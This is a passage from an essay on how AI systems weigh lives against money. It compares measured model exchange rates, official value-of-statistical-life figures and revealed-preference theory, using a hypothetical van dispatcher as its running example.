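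The critic also found that a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, had a 68 percent chance of choosing $30 for itself over saving a stranger from a terminal illness. Taken literally, this implies that a life is worth less than $30. But the model almost always saved the stranger when the critic swapped the order of the options, and it did so in either order when the question stated that taking the money meant the stranger would die. When the lead author tried the original question, the model chose to save the stranger more than 95 percent of the time. An analyst who used only one wording and order could have reported very different values for a life, depending on which they chose.

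Another problem is that the models had to choose one of the two outcomes. When other researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it consistently treated lives in different countries as equal. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this objection by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaging the results. If a model always picks option A when it is indifferent, each outcome wins half the time, which correctly records indifference. But averaging does not remove a weak leaning that the model would set aside if it could call the groups equal, and the fitted curves can turn such a leaning into a large ratio.

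The lead author also reported that letting the model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1." This suggests that the ten-to-one rate describes how GPT-4o answers without reasoning. The rate still matters for systems that skip reasoning to save money and time, but it is a poor guide to what a model does when it reasons first.

### Repeats on newer models

The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several co-authors work, applies a similar method to 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*. The dashboard ranks people, companies and countries by asking, for example, which of two countries a model would rather see gain influence. The questions contain no quantities, so the rankings cannot show whether newer models still trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a blogger's rerun of the lives experiment, which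 did include quantities, only Grok 4 Fast treated people of different races and sexes about equally.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's exchange rates stay the same across different kinds of work. They used five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 outcomes, such as preventing one death in a given region, receiving $1 million or saving 100 elephants. The models compared every pair of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and again with no task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before choosing.

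The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, but the exchange rates were much less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. If the dispatcher's implied VSL were $2 million in one setting, a change of that size would raise it to $3.8 million in another. Because the sensor's break-even rate is $3 million, the dispatcher would reject the sensor in the first setting and buy it in the second.

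This result helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues considered their utilities stable. They found that the utilities correlated strongly across versions when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation and labels, or placed the questions after long software logs. But nearly any model will rank curing a child above getting a kayak however someone asks, so a correlation over hundreds of such outcomes can stay high even when the exchange rate between two similar ones doubles.

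More capable models did not apply steadier exchange rates. The typical rate varied by a factor of 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most advanced model in the test, and by 1.69 for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. These models reasoned before answering, so reasoning does not remove the effect of context, even if it brings the rates for different nationalities closer together.

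The most extreme variation deserves less weight because of how Trhlik and colleagues calculated the rates. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, then divided one outcome's utility by another's. When an outcome's utility is close to zero, a tiny shift in it can change the ratio enormously, which may be why a tenth of the rates varied by a factor of 22 or more. The typical figure of 2.47 is less vulnerable to this. But none of the tasks was a safety analysis or a budget, so the dispatcher's rate could vary by more or less than these figures suggest.

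Rates can also change when the wording stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem, the question of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes 30 percent of the time, but only 14 percent of the time when given the same prompt nine days later. An earlier study had found a rate of 41.5 percent for the same version of the model. One possible reason is that OpenAI had changed the systems that run it. If so, a company that measures a model's rate before using it may have to keep measuring it during use.

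### Income against years of life

No one knows the right answer in these experiments, so they cannot show whether a model's rates resemble people's. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* by giving the same choices to Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The researchers started with 28 short life stories, each covering a fictional person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. In each story they varied the year of birth, the age at death (between 60 and 90) and household income (by up to a third in either direction). They sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. Respondents read two stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The sample, weighted to match the adult population, included 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

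The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to choose immediately, and in the other it could reason first. They ran the test before anyone had published the human results, so the model could not have copied them.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first. People were less consistent than the model, repeating their choice only 74 percent of the time when they saw the same pair again weeks later, so its higher agreement rate does not mean it was a better guide to people's preferences than the people themselves. After allowing for this inconsistency, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people preferred in 86 percent of pairs without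 reasoning and 92 percent with it.

Matching the majority does not require the right exchange rate. A model can pick the same life as most people because one story is much happier, and still put far too much weight on an extra year. To measure the rate, the researchers estimated how strongly choices responded to income and to length of life. They expressed the model's responses as multiples of the human ones:

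| Response, where people's response = 1 | GPT-5.4 without reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| To income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| To length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Length of life ÷ income | 1.45 | 2.27 |

The last row compares how much income GPT-5.4 and people would give up for a slightly longer life. GPT-5.4 would give up about 45 percent more than people when it answers immediately and about 127 percent more when it reasons first. For example, if people would give up 1 percent of their income, GPT-5.4 would give up about 1.45 percent without reasoning and about 2.27 percent with it.

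The 45 percent difference could be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 91 percent. The difference with reasoning is too large to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain. Reasoning therefore made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose and worse at matching how much they would pay for a longer one. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention to the most striking details of a story, while people rely more on intuition to weigh income against years.

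The researchers repeated the test on six other OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Value of a longer life compared with people's | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −72% | −82% to −62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −51% | −67% to −36% |
| GPT-4.1 | −31% | −54% to −7% |
| GPT-4o | −5% | −37% to +27% |
| o4 mini | +21% | −22% to +64% |
| o3 | +42% | −7% to +92% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | +44% | −2% to +91% |
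| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | +126% | +39% to +214% |

GPT-5.4 with reasoning valued a longer life, relative to income, about eight times as highly as GPT-4o mini did, although all these models come from one company and answered the same questions. All three estimates for models that reasoned before answering are above the human value, but the estimate for GPT-5.4 without reasoning is too, so reasoning may not fully explain the higher values.

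Telling GPT-5.4 more about each respondent changed its choices, but overall they did not match that person's choices any better. The researchers first gave it the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and the wish for a long life. In an average pair, about 20 percent of people truly prefer the less popular life, so an AI adviser that has learned the majority's preference will give them the wrong answer.

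The human choices in this study are stated preferences. Respondents didn't give up any income or gain any years, and they compared whole lives instead of small risks. Even a perfect match would show only that GPT-5.4 reproduces what Americans say in this kind of survey, not that it matches the rates implied by their jobs and purchases, or any official rate. This distinction will matter more if agencies start using AI answers as evidence for future official rates.

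### Waiting, hunger, pain and hotel rooms

Most decisions people give AI assistants involve smaller stakes. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences. On average, they required about €4.60 to wait an hour, €7 to walk an extra 5 kilometers, €15 to wait an hour for food, and €193 to endure pain.

Some of these answers are consistent with one another. Walking 5 kilometers takes about an hour, and five of the six models set similar prices for the walk and an hour's wait. All but one set a higher price when the wait also meant going hungry. But Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest payments for any inconvenience, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more. This difference alone could give two people opposite advice if they asked different assistants whether to take a cheaper, slower train.

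The value an AI planner places on time can also make it more or less cautious, even if the value it places on a life stays the same. In the earlier speed-limit example, the higher limit saved 50,000 hours for each extra death. Those hours were worth $1 million at $20 an hour, but they are worth only €230,000 at the models' average of €4.60 an hour. A planner that used this average would keep the lower limit even at a fairly low VSL.

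In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied models acting as travel assistants. They estimated how price and each feature of an option affected a model's choices, then used these effects to calculate the model's willingness to pay for each feature. If a view increases a room's chance of being chosen as much as a €15 price cut does, the implied value of the view is €15. They compared these values with economists' estimates for people, and also tested the effect of giving a model a persona or a user's past choices.

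Reusens and colleagues use the human values as a point of comparison, not as correct answers. This is sensible because an assistant that matches the average traveler can still overspend for someone who doesn't care about the view.

### Whether models act on these rates

A model's answers to a questionnaire might have little to do with how it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured which outcomes each model preferred, such as saving the lives of people of particular nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to translate texts and write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition.

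The models did not write better when an outcome they preferred was at stake. Judges who did not know which outcome that was favored the work done for it 51.2 percent of the time, which is no different from chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since 77 percent of the time they favored work from models that had been urged to try hard.

This is good evidence that the measured preferences do not motivate models as rewards motivate people. It is weaker evidence about the dispatcher, which only has to choose between a sensor and $60 and does not have to work harder for the drivers it values more. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who studied a similar kind of choice and found that models' advice about donations did follow their measured preferences.

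A driving test with nine models came closer to a real tradeoff, though it involved animals instead of people. The models could avoid obstacles but had to give something up to do so. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4 percent of the animals, and GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8 percent. All the models consistently avoided rocks, so they understood the tradeoff. When the researchers removed the mention of moral behavior from the instructions, the models almost always ran the animals over, so the wording changed what the models did and not only what they said they preferred.

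None of these experiments tested whether models rely on official VSLs. A model may give EPA's $11.7 million figure when asked and still recommend against a sensor that costs $3 million per death prevented. A researcher could test this by asking for the official figure in one conversation and varying the sensor's price in another. If the recommendation changed at about $234 per driver, it would be consistent with the $11.7 million figure.

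### When nobody chooses a source

A company might leave the exchange rate out of the dispatcher's instructions to avoid taking sides between official values and drivers' own choices. The dispatcher will still buy some sensors and reject others, and the rate implied by those decisions will depend on which model the company bought, whether the model reasons before deciding, and whether a manager asks for a safety review or a list of savings. Two depots with the same drivers and risks could get different equipment because their managers phrased the request differently.

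The best argument for not giving models a rate is that they have learned from a great deal of human writing, so their defaults may be a reasonable summary of what people value. GPT-5.4's results without reasoning partly support this. But with reasoning, its value for a longer life was much further from people's, and a company that had not run the comparison would not know which setting to trust.

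An unstated rate is also hard to challenge. If the company writes down a rate, such as $1 million or $11.7 million per life, drivers can object to it and an auditor can check whether the dispatcher's purchases are consistent with it. Otherwise, they can only infer the rate from past decisions, and it may change with the next request.

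## Reasons for AI to use official rates

When a company writes an exchange rate into its dispatcher's instructions, an official rate is the easiest one to find. There are better reasons to use it, though each holds only under certain conditions.

### Saving more lives with the same money

Suppose the dispatcher serves two depots. At one it spends up to $10 million per death prevented, and at the other it rejects any measure that costs more than $2 million per death prevented. If the company moved $10 million from the first depot's most expensive measures to measures that the second depot had rejected at $2.5 million, it would prevent four deaths instead of one. It could keep making such transfers until both depots spent up to the same amount per death prevented, but applying a single rate everywhere would achieve this directly.

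*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) looked for this kind of waste across the United States by collecting published estimates for 587 measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, but it was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

Tammy Tengs and John Graham then estimated how many lives were lost because of this pattern of spending, and Tengs described the results in a report for the NCPA, a US think tank. They used the 185 measures that had national data, and asked experts what share of its intended recipients each one reached. Together the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years, a difference that Tengs put at roughly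 60,000 lives a year. The last measure funded under this plan would have cost about $600,000 per year of life saved, so applying a single rate of $600,000 to every measure would have produced the same plan.

In one example, Tengs compares radiation controls at phosphorus plants, which cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, with screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease, which cost $236. Moving $45,000 from the controls to the screening would have shortened the lives of people near the plants by about three days in total and added 192 years to the children's lives.

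The figure of 60,000 lives is much less reliable than the example suggests. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, checked the sources behind it and reports in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that EPA had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the study. Tengs said that the study assumed no use for only 20 of its 185 measures. It must therefore have treated at least 59 measures that EPA never required as partly in use, so its calculation moved money from them that perhaps nobody was spending. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some voluntarily, but Heinzerling finds this implausible because the measures were expensive and mostly benefited people outside the company.

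The list also contained duplicates, such as arsenic controls at glass plants, which appeared at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life because two analysts had studied them. If the calculation moved money from the more expensive entry to the other, it recorded a gain that came only from the difference between the two estimates. The study also left out nonfatal illness and damage to nature, and it discounted future years of life at 5 percent, so the last of 42 years saved counted as about an eighth of a year. Both choices make toxin controls look worse, because these controls mainly prevent cancers that appear late in life.

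Given these criticisms, nobody should quote 60,000 as a measured death toll or blame regulators for it. Toxin controls accounted for only about 5 percent of the possible gain, and medicine for more than half. The case of the two depots still holds, because it depends on the company being able to move money between them and not on these data. The company can do that within its own safety budget, but it can't move money between its vans and a hospital's screening program.

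The arithmetic also supports any shared rate, official or not. A company that used $3 million at every depot would be just as consistent. An official rate is more useful for keeping separate organizations consistent with one another, because they can all adopt it without negotiating. Analysts left to choose for themselves have differed widely. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 24 benefit-cost analyses that put a dollar value on lives and found that 15 of them used lost earnings, a method that assigns little value to the lives of retired people.

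### A number that outsiders can check

Unlike a language model's default rate, an official rate is public. Agencies also publish the assumptions behind their results, so critics can redo the calculation. In 2001 EPA tightened the limit on arsenic in drinking water, at a cost of about $210 million a year. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calculated that the yearly benefits could be from zero to $3.8 billion. Graham, who ran the same office from 2001 to 2006, thought this range was misleading because the values in the middle were more likely than the extremes. *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* describes his simulation of 2,500 runs, with VSLs between $0.7 million and $33 million. The benefits averaged $382 million and exceeded the costs in 64 percent of the runs. The article lists Graham's assumptions, so readers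 can dispute them too.

EPA's repeal of vehicle climate standards in February 2026 drew similar scrutiny. The agency had estimated that the repeal would save Americans money. In August, Resources for the Future estimated that it would cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes another analysis, which corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion. Publishing the numbers let outsiders find the problems, but both analyses came out after the repeal and so did not prevent it.

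People also notice when an agency drops an official value. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported the concerns of Mary Rice, a lung specialist at Harvard, three days after EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of cleaner air. A developer that retrained a model could change the model's default rate just as much without announcing the change, or even knowing about it.

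An official rate is a sensible default for a company because evidence and expert review support it, but a government's authority to set a rate covers only its own decisions. The US transport department's value of a statistical life binds analysts who answer to an elected administration. A delivery company's managers don't answer to that administration, and another country's government has no reason to accept an American number. A company that won't pay for a safer van therefore can't justify that decision to a driver just by saying that the government uses the same figure.

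### When people pay for their own protection

A dispatcher that used a national value of a statistical life (VSL) would not fit worse sensors in a poor district just because drivers there would pay less for them. Whether this equal treatment helps poorer people depends on who pays. Sunstein (2013) examines the different cases in *The value of a statistical life*.

Sunstein starts with Easy Cases, in which the people a rule protects pay its whole cost. Suppose everyone faces a 1-in-100,000 risk from their drinking water and, knowing this, would pay at most $60 to remove it. A rule that removes the risk but adds $100 to every water bill forces people to buy something they think is not worth the price, when they could have spent the money on food, education or protection from a bigger danger. Sunstein concludes that regulators should use what people are willing to pay, because it makes them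 better off and respects their right to run their own lives.

The same reasoning counts against a uniform value. If poorer people would pay $45 to remove the risk and the national median is $90, requiring everyone to buy $90 worth of protection makes poorer people pay more than it is worth to them. Sunstein compares this to requiring everyone to buy a Volvo. A government that wants to help could give a subsidy or cash instead. In Easy Cases, the VSL should ideally differ between people and between risks. This reasoning supports the method behind official rates much more than the use of one number for everyone.

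Some real cases come close to this. Households pay for cleaner drinking water through their bills. When the United States introduced insurance for workplace injuries, the wages of nonunion workers fell by almost exactly the expected value of their new benefits.

The case is harder when other people pay part of the cost, as with clean-air rules, which disproportionately benefit poorer Americans. Suppose poor residents would each pay $45 for the protection a rule gives them, but the rule costs $60 per resident, which wealthy shareholders pay. The rule fails a cost-benefit test by $15 per resident, but it may still do more good than harm, since $60 matters little to the shareholders. It would pass if regulators valued everyone's protection at a uniform $90. Sunstein accepts that a uniform value may be justified here, although he thinks income tax is a better way to redistribute money. Because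 regulators cannot measure well-being directly, he advises them to follow the cost-benefit result unless they have a compelling reason not to.

Equal treatment is therefore a good reason for the dispatcher to use the official rate if the company pays for sensors out of profits, but a poor one if it deducts the cost from drivers' wages.

### One company in two countries

A national value treats people equally only within one country. By the OECD's averages, the VSL is about $1 million in poorer countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in rich ones. If the dispatcher ran vans in Germany and Kenya, the $60 sensor would be worth at least $142 to a German driver and about $20 to a Kenyan one. The dispatcher would follow the same method in both countries but fit the sensor only in Germany.

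The OECD recommends using national values of life even for policies that affect several countries. But it accepts that a common value may sometimes be justifiable, for example within the European Union, so that similar deaths get similar consideration. An AI system instructed to "use official rates" would still have to choose between national values and a common one.

Sunstein's distinction about who pays applies here. If Kenyan drivers would have to pay for the sensor, a German rate would force them to buy something they might not want. But if the company pays from one worldwide safety budget, national rates would lead it to spend $7 million to prevent a death in Germany while refusing to spend $3 million to prevent one in Kenya. A common rate would save more lives with that budget. The company would have to choose and defend that rate itself, since no government sets one for both countries.

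### Averages and mistakes

An average can be more accurate than the individual judgments that go into it. Suppose each driver would pay $200 to remove a 1-in-50,000 risk of death if they knew its true size. But half overestimate the risk by 50 percent and would pay $300, and half underestimate it by 50 percent and would pay $100. A dispatcher that copied individual drivers would use the wrong value for every driver. The average is $200, which gives the correct value of a statistical life, $10 million.

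Averaging people's choices cancels out their mistakes only if some people overestimate danger and others underestimate it, and Dorman and Boden think workers often underestimate it. Sunstein imagines a nation of people like Homer Simpson, the reckless and overoptimistic cartoon character. The average value of life based on their choices would be far too low, and a government that cared about their welfare would not use it. He thinks errors may not be a serious problem across large groups of real workers, but he treats this as an open question.

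Another error comes from counting only what people would pay to reduce their own risks. If John would pay $25 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk to himself, and his wife Jane would pay another $25 to remove the same risk to him, counting only John's payment gives a VSL of $2.5 million instead of $5 million. Averaging over millions of people like John does not correct this omission, which Sunstein calls a real problem with current practice.

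Averages also hide differences that are not mistakes. In another of Sunstein's examples, people would pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in a car crash and $100 to avoid the same risk of dying from cancer. An official value of $75 would make them buy too much car safety and too little protection from cancer. The OECD's evidence suggests that the loss from using one value is usually small, since the OECD found no significant effect of the type of risk except for cancer. Even for cancer, it recommends no adjustment because its data could not support a specific one.

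Differences between people are larger, and Sunstein sees only practical obstacles to accounting for them. He says regulators do not know each person's values, and most rules have to apply to large groups. Neither obstacle applies to an AI assistant that advises a single driver.

### Large risks

Official rates usually cover risks of around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per person, according to Lisa Robinson of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Americans would pay about $1,200 on average to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $12 million. At that rate, removing a 1-in-20 risk would be worth $600,000, which few people could pay.

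The amounts people can pay are also a poor guide to large risks. Sunstein describes a poor community where polluted water kills 1 in 20 people each year. The residents can offer only $1 each to remove the risk, but removing it costs $2 each. He thinks a government should pay for the cleanup anyway instead of charging the residents. A risk that large may violate their rights regardless of what they would pay.

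In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the standard figure of $10 million per life to the risk that advanced AI will kill everyone. He multiplies it by a 1 percent risk and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). This is equivalent to valuing a 1 percent risk as a hundred separate risks of 1 in 10,000, at $1,000 each. But someone who has already paid $1,000 fifty times has less money left and will be more reluctant to pay the next $1,000.

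Jones's full model allows for this. If people cut their consumption by half, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them. The main version assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also gives a shortcut, which ignores both the rising value of money and the diminishing returns from spending:

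share of GDP ≈ (0.5 × 1% × 120) − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 40%

The 120 is the value of a person's remaining life at the end of the decade, in years of consumption. The shortcut's answer is two and a half times the model's. For a risk of 0.5 percent, the shortcut gives 10 percent of GDP and the model gives 8.3 percent, so scaling up causes a smaller error when the risk is smaller.

The model still relies on a $10 million figure from people who faced small personal risks and expected their families and country to outlive them. Nobody has measured what people would pay to avoid a danger that would kill everyone they know at once, and the amount could be much higher. Jones also gives no weight to future generations in the main version of the model, which lowers the result.

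The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough comparison. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, while multiplying that risk by the value of a life would justify giving up about 35 percent. But the 4 percent bought only partial protection, and Jones does not claim it was the right amount.

Jones also reaches a more modest conclusion that does not require a precise VSL: spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. This conclusion fails mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. An AI system could reasonably use the model to compare such scenarios, but it should not tell people that they would each pay $100,000, because no one has asked them.

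### People already in danger

A VSL also stops being useful once it is clear who will die. Graham traces the distinction between identified and statistical lives to the economist Thomas Schelling and gives the example of a trapped coal miner. Before an accident, a mine's safety budget slightly reduces the risk to hundreds of people. Afterward, one known person faces a very high risk, and the official rate, which is based on choices about small risks, is a poor guide to what that person or anyone else would give to save them.

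If a driver were trapped in a van in a snowdrift, the dispatcher should therefore not call off the search when its cost reached $11.7 million. Some scholars worry that societies spend too much on rescues and too little on prevention. Graham points out that the people saved by safety rules are as real as emergency room patients, even if nobody learns their names. This is a good reason not to spend the sensor budget on rescues, but it is not a reason to abandon someone once a rescue reaches a certain cost.

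### Harm to other people

The best-known case of a company setting lives against money is the Ford Pinto memo. According to WardsAuto's summary of findings by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators who were considering a stricter fuel-leak standard, and used the regulators' own value for a life. The memo concerned rollover fires in American vehicles in general, rather than rear-end crashes in the Pinto, and did not discuss the cost of lawsuits. This contradicts the popular version, in which Ford compared the price of fixing the Pinto's fuel tank with the cost of paying its victims and left the tank unfixed.

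Mother Jones (1977) printed the calculation:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved from fire | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137 million** |

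The standard's benefits would have matched its costs if a life were valued at about $690,000. Prices roughly tripled between 1972 and 1990, so EPA's later VSL of $4.8 million in 1990 dollars equals about $1.5 million at the memo's prices. The standard would have passed easily at that value, and the later official rate would therefore have reversed the answer reached by deferring to the official rate of the day.

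A better rate would still have left a problem, because a VSL measures what people would pay to reduce a risk to themselves. The person who burns may be a passenger who never chose the car, while the manufacturer or the buyer keeps the $11. People also tend to demand more to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. In Sunstein's example, someone would pay $25 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk but would want $100 to take one on. These amounts imply VSLs of $2.5 million and $10 million. He notes that wage studies seem to avoid this gap, but one worker's acceptance of a wage doesn't mean that someone else has consented to a risk.

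Heinzerling argues that pricing lives in this way amounts to letting one person kill another whenever avoiding the death would cost too much. Graham replies that regulators are investing in protection from small risks before anyone knows who will be hurt, and that they should not make such decisions by treating every later death as a murder. This is a good defense of a regulator, who spends other people's money to protect the public, but a weaker one of a company that creates the danger and keeps the money it saves by not reducing it.

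The dispatcher cannot avoid imposing some risk, because any van might hit a pedestrian. It could treat speed limits and other legal duties as fixed, and use an official rate only to decide which extra precautions to buy. It would then never use $11.7 million per life to argue that sufficiently valuable deliveries justify speeding past a school.

### Whether lives and money can be compared

Some critics object to putting a price on life at all. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people should value different things in different ways, treating money as something to use and persons with respect. A parent who takes a dangerous job to support a family is meeting an obligation, so the wage does not show what the parent thinks their life is worth. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that a price for small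 risks cannot stand in for the loss of a life. They want decision makers to consider costs and harms together without converting them into a single sum. Sunstein agrees that willingness to pay is irrelevant to some questions. For example, the law forbids sexual harassment no matter how much harassers would pay to continue.

The usual reply is that refusing to state a rate does not avoid using one, as with the dispatcher that had none in its instructions. In another of Robinson's examples, published by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a rule costs $400 million a year and prevents 200 deaths. At a VSL of $12 million, its benefits exceed its costs, but they would not if the rule cost $4 billion. People who refuse to price lives still have to accept or reject each version. If they accept the first and reject the second, they have acted as though preventing a death were worth between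 $2 million and $20 million.

This reply is weaker than its defenders suggest. An observer can calculate a rate from any decision, but the person who made it may have been thinking about duty or fairness, and may have good reasons to decide differently in other cases. A town could reasonably spend more to stop a factory from poisoning its residents than to prevent the same number of deaths among skiers, who chose the risk.

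Anderson's argument does not justify fitting a sensor at one depot and refusing it at another when the drivers, the risk and the price are the same. Using a stated rate for repeated decisions prevents such arbitrary differences, and it does not require claiming that the rate measures what a life is worth. Graham also recommends giving decision makers the moral and other unpriced considerations separately from the dollar figures. The dispatcher could do this by reporting the sensors' $3 million cost, the one death they prevent and who bears the risk before it applies any rate.

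## Reasons for AI to follow people's observed choices

The case for official rates is weakest when the person who pays for a safety measure also bears the risk it reduces. A driver considering a collision sensor for their own van is nearly in this position, although the sensor also benefits people in other cars. An AI adviser could use the driver's own choices here instead of a national rate.

### What an average leaves out

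Suppose the driver considers the $60 sensor and declines it. An adviser that bought the sensor anyway, because $11.7 million per life makes it worth $234, would be spending a competent adult's money to protect them from a danger they had decided to accept. Many people would object even if the purchase turned out well. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) suggests that choices can guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else." On this view, the adviser does not have to show that declining the sensor is good for the driver.

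The driver may also know things that the adviser does not. The sensor's 1-in-50,000 benefit is a fleet average. A driver who works a quarter of the usual hours gets about a quarter of the benefit, which is worth $58.50 at the official rate. This driver could agree with EPA about the value of a life and still be right to keep the $60. Another driver might know that the van's tires are bald and that replacing them would prevent more accidents for the same money. No national survey contains these facts, and drivers can act on them without having to explain them.

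People also differ in how much they value safety. An adviser that used a VSL of $11.7 million for everyone would recommend the $60 sensor to a driver whose VSL is $1 million. It would also advise a driver whose VSL is $22.4 million against buying a $300 version that is worth $448 to them. Smaller differences, such as the one between combat soldiers and other soldiers in the Army study, can cause the same errors.

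Respect for the driver's authority is a strong reason to accept the driver's decision to decline the sensor, but a weaker reason to calculate a VSL from that decision and use it to choose the driver's routes or first-aid kit. The adviser would then be predicting what the driver wants, and the prediction would be wrong if the driver declined the sensor for a reason other than placing a low value on safety.

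### From a choice to a preference

Economists have argued about this kind of inference since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics. As Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, most economists thought nobody could measure utility, so Samuelson wanted to base the theory of consumer demand on observable choices alone. His main condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires a simple kind of consistency. Someone who buys winter tires when they could have bought the sensor should not buy the sensor on another day when they could have bought the tires.

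In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger version of this condition has the same implications for demand as the older utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a limited set of choices. This research began as an attempt to eliminate utility, but it gave economists a way to calculate it, and they now use the result to predict unobserved choices. An AI system does much the same when it estimates a driver's VSL from past purchases.

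Amartya Sen (1993) objected in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses his example of a guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. The guest picks nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. But the guest likes apples and leaves the last one only to be polite.

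Motives matter for safety too. A driver might take an icy route to spare a colleague who has a new baby. An AI system that treated this as evidence of a low VSL would recommend less protection for someone who took a risk out of kindness. In a 1977 passage, which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen complained that economists use one ranking of options to represent a person's interests, welfare, ideals and behavior, and asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

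The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, because choices also depend on beliefs. Beck illustrates the problem with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would be likely to mispredict what Sam eats next.

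Suppose someone refuses to pay $50 for a 1-in-100,000 cut in their risk of death. If they know the size of the cut, their VSL is below $5 million. But if they believe the cut is only 1 in 1,000,000, their VSL could be anything up to $50 million. A person with a VSL of $11.7 million would refuse if they thought the cut was smaller than about 1 in 234,000. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell whether this person disagrees with EPA about the value of safety or with the manufacturer about how well the product works.

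An AI adviser can explain the risk and ask again, which economists cannot do with old purchase records. Hausman accepts that choices reveal preferences in an ordinary sense once the person's beliefs are known. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks even this claim is too strong. An investor who wants the highest return and knows which fund offers it may still buy a different one by mistake or because of a sudden emotion. A system that learns from taps on a phone will record many such slips.

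Some defenders of revealed preference reply that a preference in economics is only a pattern in someone's choices, so it involves no claim about the person's mind. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are as real as electrons, which scientists also can't observe directly. Beck's response, which matters more for AI, is that an observer who only wants to predict choices may still need to know the person's beliefs. For example, a driver who has refused to buy sensors might start buying them after learning the true size of the risk, and a system that had recorded only the refusals would not predict the change.

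### Telling goals from errors

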